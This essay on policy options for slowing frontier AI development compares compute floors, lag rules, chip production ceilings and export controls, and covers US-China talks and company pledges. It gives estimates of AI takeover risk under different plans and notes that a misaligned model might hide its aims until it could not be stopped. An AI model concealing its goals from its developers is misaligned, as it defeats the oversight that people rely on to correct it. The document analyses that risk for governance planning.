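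However large the lead is, officials would have to decide how much of it they were willing to give up. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable slowing down, but nobody could say how far would be enough. Qian thinks the answer depends more on fear than on measurements, and that people worry about Chinese advantages that matter little in the short run. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but a shortage of advanced chips limits how much of it AI companies can use. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

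A government that wants to get ahead before slowing down could postpone the slowdown indefinitely if it never considers its lead large enough. It could guard against this by deciding beforehand how large a lead would allow it to slow down and how small a lead would make it speed up again.

### Threats against countries that stay out

MIRI would rather build a coalition than have one country slow down alone. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips, refuse to import their AI services, and let countries that join use supervised computing clusters. MIRI expects the United States and China to be founding members, so the plan is much better suited to smaller holdouts than to a refusal by China.

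If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, MIRI's draft agreement would allow the coalition to impose sanctions, then disrupt the project through cyber operations, and finally seize or disable its hardware. MIRI compares this with how other countries have treated North Korea and Iran, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

Threats of sabotage could also make the race worse. MIRI warns that partial agreements require "ever more invasive and destabilizing countermeasures", and that members who weren't sure they could stop an outsider might abandon the agreement and race too. China makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons, so an attack on its data centres might not stop its research and could start a war.

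### What companies have promised

Companies face the same problem among themselves, since each could fall behind if it slowed down alone. Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 partly for this reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It still paused some training that summer, so the weaker policy didn't rule out pauses, but outsiders can no longer rely on one.

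On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say what the tools should be or ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

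Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted the government to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to slow down later but didn't want a pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to a slowdown, but admitting them doesn't oblige the company to slow down. Anthropic has since gone a little further with its 14-day version of the lag rule.

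On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would mainly risk its reputation. The external auditor could still help if Congress or the administration later wanted to enforce a compute floor, because the companies would already be used to outside inspection.

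### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue. The White House expected the next exchange by November, the State Council in November.

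Besides an incident channel, the Center for American Progress had hoped the governments would define which AI dangers were serious enough to justify slowing down and set up a working group on how each could do so. It also wanted both countries to publish their research on alignment and control.

Even the details of the channel were unsettled. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Researcher Christopher LaRoche gives an example of why this matters: if American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate.

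Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government announced a limit on how fast it would develop AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

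Chan also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. But steps to protect that lead can make the talks harder. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will also have to address unresolved tariff issues.

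## Comparing the measures with a full halt and putting them in order

The table compares each measure with a full halt by how much delay it would bring, what it would still allow, what governments would have to check, and what would probably happen if the rule failed. The length of the delay is not enough on its own, because a month gained just before AI becomes dangerous is probably worth more than one gained years earlier. A rule that holds for two years can still do harm if companies then race ahead with the chips they bought in the meantime.

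Governments have tried almost none of these measures, so each duration is labelled as modelled, estimated or asserted. Modelled durations come from calculations with assumed inputs, estimated ones from someone's interpretation of real data, and asserted ones from statements backed by little or no calculation.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Time it could buy, and when | Main check | If the rule fails |
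|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Training and research towards more capable AI | Use of existing models | Decades (asserted), at today's capability | Nearly all chips located and their use verified | The race restarts, perhaps with a hidden project ahead |
| Plan A | Fast progress in algorithms | Supervised training on many more chips | 10 years (asserted), about half of it near top human level | The same | The race restarts with far more chips |
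| Short training stop | Training and experiments | Sales to customers, cheaper inference | At most its own length, such as 3 months (estimated), whenever governments impose it | Auditors at known companies, or a shutdown | Capabilities jump |
| Compute floors or a research cap | Most capabilities R&D | A small research budget, better algorithms | 1 to 5 extra years per year of progress at first (modelled), mostly at lower capability | Auditors who can sort computing jobs by purpose | Companies relabel research |
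| Nine-month lag rule | Research by the newest models | Training, sales, research with older models | Up to 4 to 11 months per year of progress now (estimated), more at high capability (modelled) | Auditors who can recognise AI R&D | New models secretly help build their successors |
| Risk ceiling | Whatever assessors find too dangerous | Work that assessors accept as safe | No set time; it should come when risk is highest (asserted) | Independent assessors with an employee's access | Dangerous work continues with official approval |
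| Ceiling on chip production | Growth in compute | Existing chips, better algorithms | 4 years if superintelligence is 4 years away (modelled), starting slowly | Inspectors at factories | Untracked factories supply whoever wants to race |
| Export controls | Chip sales to some countries | Development everywhere else | None at the frontier; perhaps 2 more months of American lead (asserted) | Sellers' records and customs | Smuggling continues |
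| Data-centre moratorium | New sites | Existing sites, sites elsewhere | Very little from a 4-month local pause (estimated), a year or more later | Permits and grid connections | Stored chips come online together |
| Tax on AI output | Some sales and investment | Research inside companies | Unknown | Company accounts | Companies pay the tax and carry on |
| Any American rule while China stays out | Some American development | Chinese development | 6 to 12 months in total (estimated) | Auditors at home, intelligence on China | China takes the lead |

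The last row limits what the domestic rules above it can achieve. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, while the AI Futures Project says about a year. Compute floors that stretch one year of progress into three would therefore help much less if only the United States adopted them than if China did too.

The lag rule's delay of 4 to 11 months is an upper limit. It is based on METR's study of Anthropic, which implies that a year's progress would have taken 1.3 to 1.9 years without help from AI. Floors look stronger today, but more chips would erode much of their effect within two years. The AI Futures Project recommends adopting either the floors or the lag rule, not both.

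### A halt, a deal, a lead or a race

*AI 2040* compares Plan A, the plan it recommends, with four others. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Plan A slows frontier development through a deal with China, and Plan S shuts it down. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time. Under Plan C, the United States uses its lead to work on safety, and under Plan D it races. Most domestic fallback measures amount to a version of Plan C. The AI Futures Project also has a Plan C+, and cites its comparison of C+ with Plan D to argue that a year's lead, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially.

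People connected with the project have put numbers on several of these paths.

| Path | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A for ten years, done well | 95% chance of a great future | One of Plan A's authors |
| Plan A | About 15% chance of total catastrophe | Kokotajlo |
| Ten years of harsh compute caps, with no exemption for safety research | 50% chance of a great future | The author who gave 95% |
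| American risk ceiling, staying ahead of China | About 40% chance of an AI takeover | AI Futures Project, as an example |
| Full speed | 75% chance of an AI takeover | AI Futures Project, as an example |
| Plan D | 20% chance of a great future | The author who gave 95% |

These are all judgements, and they measure different things, since a future can avoid an AI takeover and still not be great. One author estimates that a crude ten-year slowdown adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a great future, and that running it well adds another 45. He gives no figure for a slowdown of less than a year, which is what a country acting alone could probably get.

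An earlier set of estimates has a similar spread. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. His letters don't match those in *AI 2040* because he ranks plans by how much support safety work has. His estimates aren't independent confirmation, since Mowshowitz counts him among the people behind *AI 2040*.

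The authors don't expect Plan A, their preferred plan, to happen. Friedman reports that they individually give it a 3–15% chance, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. The Japanese site Timewell reports 25–50% for Plan D. A government that wants to slow AI development will therefore probably have to start without a deal.

Whether a halt would be better than Plan A depends partly on how long it would last. Friedman cites an estimate by Plan A's authors that its agreement has roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years intact and a 14% chance of lasting 30. A halt meant to last decades would need much better odds than this, but its odds might be worse because its members would have fewer new benefits to share.

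Some versions of Plan S accept that the deal will end, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes these as the best ones. The world would stop making frontier systems more capable, spend several years planning a safe way forward, and then resume. This is close to Plan A with a longer pause at the beginning.

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S but doesn't think attempting Plan A would be "completely fatal". In comments collected by Mowshowitz, Soares says Plan A might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut everything down, and Greenblatt argues that Plan A still works reasonably well when governments carry out only part of it, because verification and openness are useful by themselves and can lead to better versions of the plan. If Greenblatt is right, a government that can't get the whole plan should start with auditors and access to information, even before it decides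 how much to slow down.

### Why safety work can matter more than months

The author who gives a well-run slowdown 95% and a crude one 50% thinks people pay too much attention to how long a slowdown lasts. If the aim is to avoid losing control of superintelligence, delay helps mostly through the safety work finished before anyone builds it, so a five-year slowdown could help more than a ten-year one if more of that work got done.

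One reason is that AI systems could do much of the alignment research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could do it in a few years.

Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment for ten years, completing 10,000 researcher-years of work. If the slowdown lasts only five years, but during the last two AI systems do as much useful work as another 9,000 people, the same 1,000 people and the AI systems together complete 23,000 researcher-years, more than twice as much.

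This works only if people can tell good AI research from bad. Soares expects humans working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and to push ahead when they should back off. If so, many of the extra researcher-years would be worthless, and some would do harm by creating false confidence.

The work also has to apply to the systems that companies eventually build. A long pause before the transformer was invented would have left researchers studying designs that the industry soon abandoned. Developers also need to be able to use a design that people can monitor, even if it may be less efficient. The author calls this lost efficiency a safety tax, and a company with spare compute can accept more of it than one that is short of chips.

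By this standard, a complete training stop does badly because it also halts large safety experiments. Compute floors do better, since they reserve compute for safety research. A lag rule without exemptions would deny safety researchers the best AI assistants, and a production ceiling would make safe but inefficient designs harder to adopt. A risk ceiling fits the argument best, if assessors can make it work.

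But Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months won't be enough time. A misaligned model might hide its aims until nobody could stop it, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each fault. They might also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. More researchers can shorten some of this work, but not the training runs themselves.

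### Whether partial measures are enough

Kokotajlo thinks that solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and a country acting alone can probably gain a year at most. If both estimates are right, domestic measures alone will not provide enough time to solve alignment.

The rules would also weaken as algorithms improved. Some readers of *AI 2040* fear that small-scale research will produce a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on large clusters would not stop that. One reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but a single such method found without it would be enough to get around the limits.

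Hidden projects are a greater danger when tracking is poor. The Plan A author quoted above puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on track to, at around 20%, even though Plan A assumes that governments find nearly all the chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute, so a deal that counted only China's legal chips would miss a large part of that compute.

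Even a weak rule can take a long time to introduce. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal points out that writing an American regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months. Companies can then sue, and a single judge can freeze the rule during the case. A government that started after the danger became obvious could easily be too late. Existing powers such as export controls can work faster, but so far the US government has used them to limit releases, not research.

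A weak rule might use up the political will for a strong one. Politicians could claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies could point to the burdens they had already accepted. If nothing bad happened, people might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. The White House Accord carries some of this risk because it lets companies show they have accepted oversight without slowing down at all.

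These arguments show that partial measures are a poor substitute for a working international deal, but they don't show that governments should wait for one. The AI Futures Project argues that early limits set a precedent and help officials learn how to enforce stricter ones. It also worries that a government planning to wait for the Automated Coder milestone might change its mind and never act. All its members want the government to try a moderate slowdown immediately.

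*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but that its supporters should admit the trade-offs and be ready to reject particular measures if the evidence turns against them. The Plan A author who warns that a badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off still thinks a simple one is probably better than nothing.

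The worry about political will is hard to test. It is strongest for rules that are expensive and create nothing a later rule could use, such as a long moratorium on data centres. A safety floor with embedded auditors is easier to defend, because the auditors will already be in place if the government needs a stricter rule. Lawmakers could also specify in advance what would trigger a stricter rule, so that supporters wouldn't have to win the argument again during a crisis.

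### What delay costs

Any measure that works also delays some of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would give up beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The longer governments delay AI, the more those risks add up, until further delay does more harm than good. He thinks this point is decades away, not centuries.

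How much delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk from AI. Suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%, so the chance of avoiding one rises from 25% to 60%. Other dangers would need a 58% chance of causing a catastrophe during the delay to cancel that gain. If the slowdown cut the risk only from 2% to 1%, a 1% chance would be enough. Both calculations overstate the harm from delay by assuming that faster AI would prevent all the other catastrophes, but they leave out smaller losses, such as deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

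Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should therefore oppose expensive measures. Mowshowitz does not share this doubt, but he agrees that people who do should oppose such measures. They might still accept a lag rule or a risk ceiling, which would cost little if AI improved slowly.

The loss is smaller when people can keep using existing models. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if AI stayed at today's level, over the next 20 years it would change the world about as much as the internet did. Compute floors could speed up some of that change by moving chips from research to serving customers. A general shutdown would slow it, so a shutdown would have to prevent a much greater danger to be worth the loss.

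### An order for each kind of failure

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its treaty all at once. Scher and colleagues describe the treaty as an end goal and propose stages leading to it from present conditions. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Fallback measures could serve as the early stages of either plan, as long as each one produces something the next one needs, such as a better chip count or experienced auditors.

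The right order depends on which part of the tracking has failed. The one below is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| What has failed | Start with | Then add | Keep in reserve | Tighten when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some chips are missing | Inspectors at chip factories and an amnesty for owners who declare old chips | A short training stop during the count, then a research cap at known companies | Ceiling on chip production | The missing chips could complete a dangerous training run within a year |
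| Nobody can verify use | Ceiling on chip production, and inspectors inside companies if governments accept them | A training stop, then a research cap, as inspectors gain access | Brief shutdown of most chips | A site refuses inspectors or its records don't match its work |
| A major country stays out | Safety floor of 5–20%, embedded auditors and better security | Compute floors or a lag rule, then a risk ceiling | Complete training stop | The other country adopts similar limits, or AI sharply accelerates research |

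**When some chips are unaccounted for**, the first priority is to control the production of new ones, because every month of uncontrolled production makes chips harder to count. An amnesty should bring in many of the smuggled chips if the Chinese government supports it.

The trigger in this row can be a number of chips. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden sites, a cluster of about 32,000 H100e could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, 11,000 will be enough next year and 3,500 the year after. In little more than a year, the limit would fall to roughly the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Governments should base the limit on whatever size of run they consider dangerous, but the number of chips needed will shrink at the same rate.

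Tightening the research cap at that point would do little, because a hidden project wouldn't obey it. Governments would need to search harder, demand access to suspicious buildings and stop companies from publishing efficient new algorithms. They might also let the legal projects advance slowly, so a hidden one couldn't catch up as easily.

**When nobody can verify how compute is used**, the choice depends on whether governments will let foreign inspectors into their companies. With good access, inspectors can enforce a training stop within months and move to a research cap later. Without it, a production ceiling is the only lasting measure in the table that governments can check from outside a data centre. A ceiling takes months to have an effect, so a shutdown has to remain available for emergencies. Meanwhile, governments should build and test network taps, and replace the shutdown plan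 with a milder one once the taps work.

When China stays out, the United States has to use its lead carefully. The AI Futures Project would generally start with a training pause, while Calero prefers a cap and a tax on research compute. A pause uses up the lead faster than a partial slowdown, so it is better saved for a serious incident or a sudden jump in capability.

A safety floor and auditors would use up little of the lead, so they can start immediately. The stricter rules should follow at about the Automated Coder milestone, but regulators need a trigger they can measure. One possibility is a finding that AI has doubled the speed of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic had already reached a 1.9-fold speedup in October, most of it due to AI, so a government that chose this trigger would have to prepare the stricter rules now.

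This row also needs a trigger for loosening. Given the delays assumed earlier in noticing that China was catching up and in restarting American training, the United States would have to start speeding up before its lead fell below three months.

### Deciding when to relax the limits

A slowdown also needs an agreed way to end, which the two main plans leave fairly open. MIRI's halt would last until its members agreed to lift it, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A lets its pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A country that wanted to resume could argue at any time that the work was finished.

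A June 2026 survey of existing international agreements recommends a different arrangement for an example scenario. The limits would last for a fixed period. The parties would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

The main advantage is that governments wouldn't have to write detailed safety standards before anyone knew what the standards should be. They would also avoid arguing every month about whether to resume. But the deal would need a rule for what happens if the organisation can't agree. If the limits expired automatically, any member that wanted to race could block a decision, and if they continued automatically, a member that wanted a permanent halt could do the same.

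The length of the period should depend on how long the rule can stay effective. Three months might suit an interim deal, which is meant to give governments time to negotiate. A percentage cap on research compute needs a review well before 16 months, because by then growth in a leading company's chips could restore its research compute to the old level. For a country acting alone, the period can't be longer than its lead allows.

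The organisation could raise the limits in steps, which would reduce the jump in capabilities when the limits ended. Before each step, it could require auditors to confirm that companies had followed the current limit, and independent assessors to accept a safety case for the next one. If companies did not meet both conditions, the current limit would stay.

The right to withdraw would make a deal easier to sign, but it would also give a country that wanted to race a legal way out. The parties would need to define extraordinary circumstances narrowly and require enough notice for the others to respond. With the large stock of chips that Plan A allows, even a few weeks' notice could be too short.
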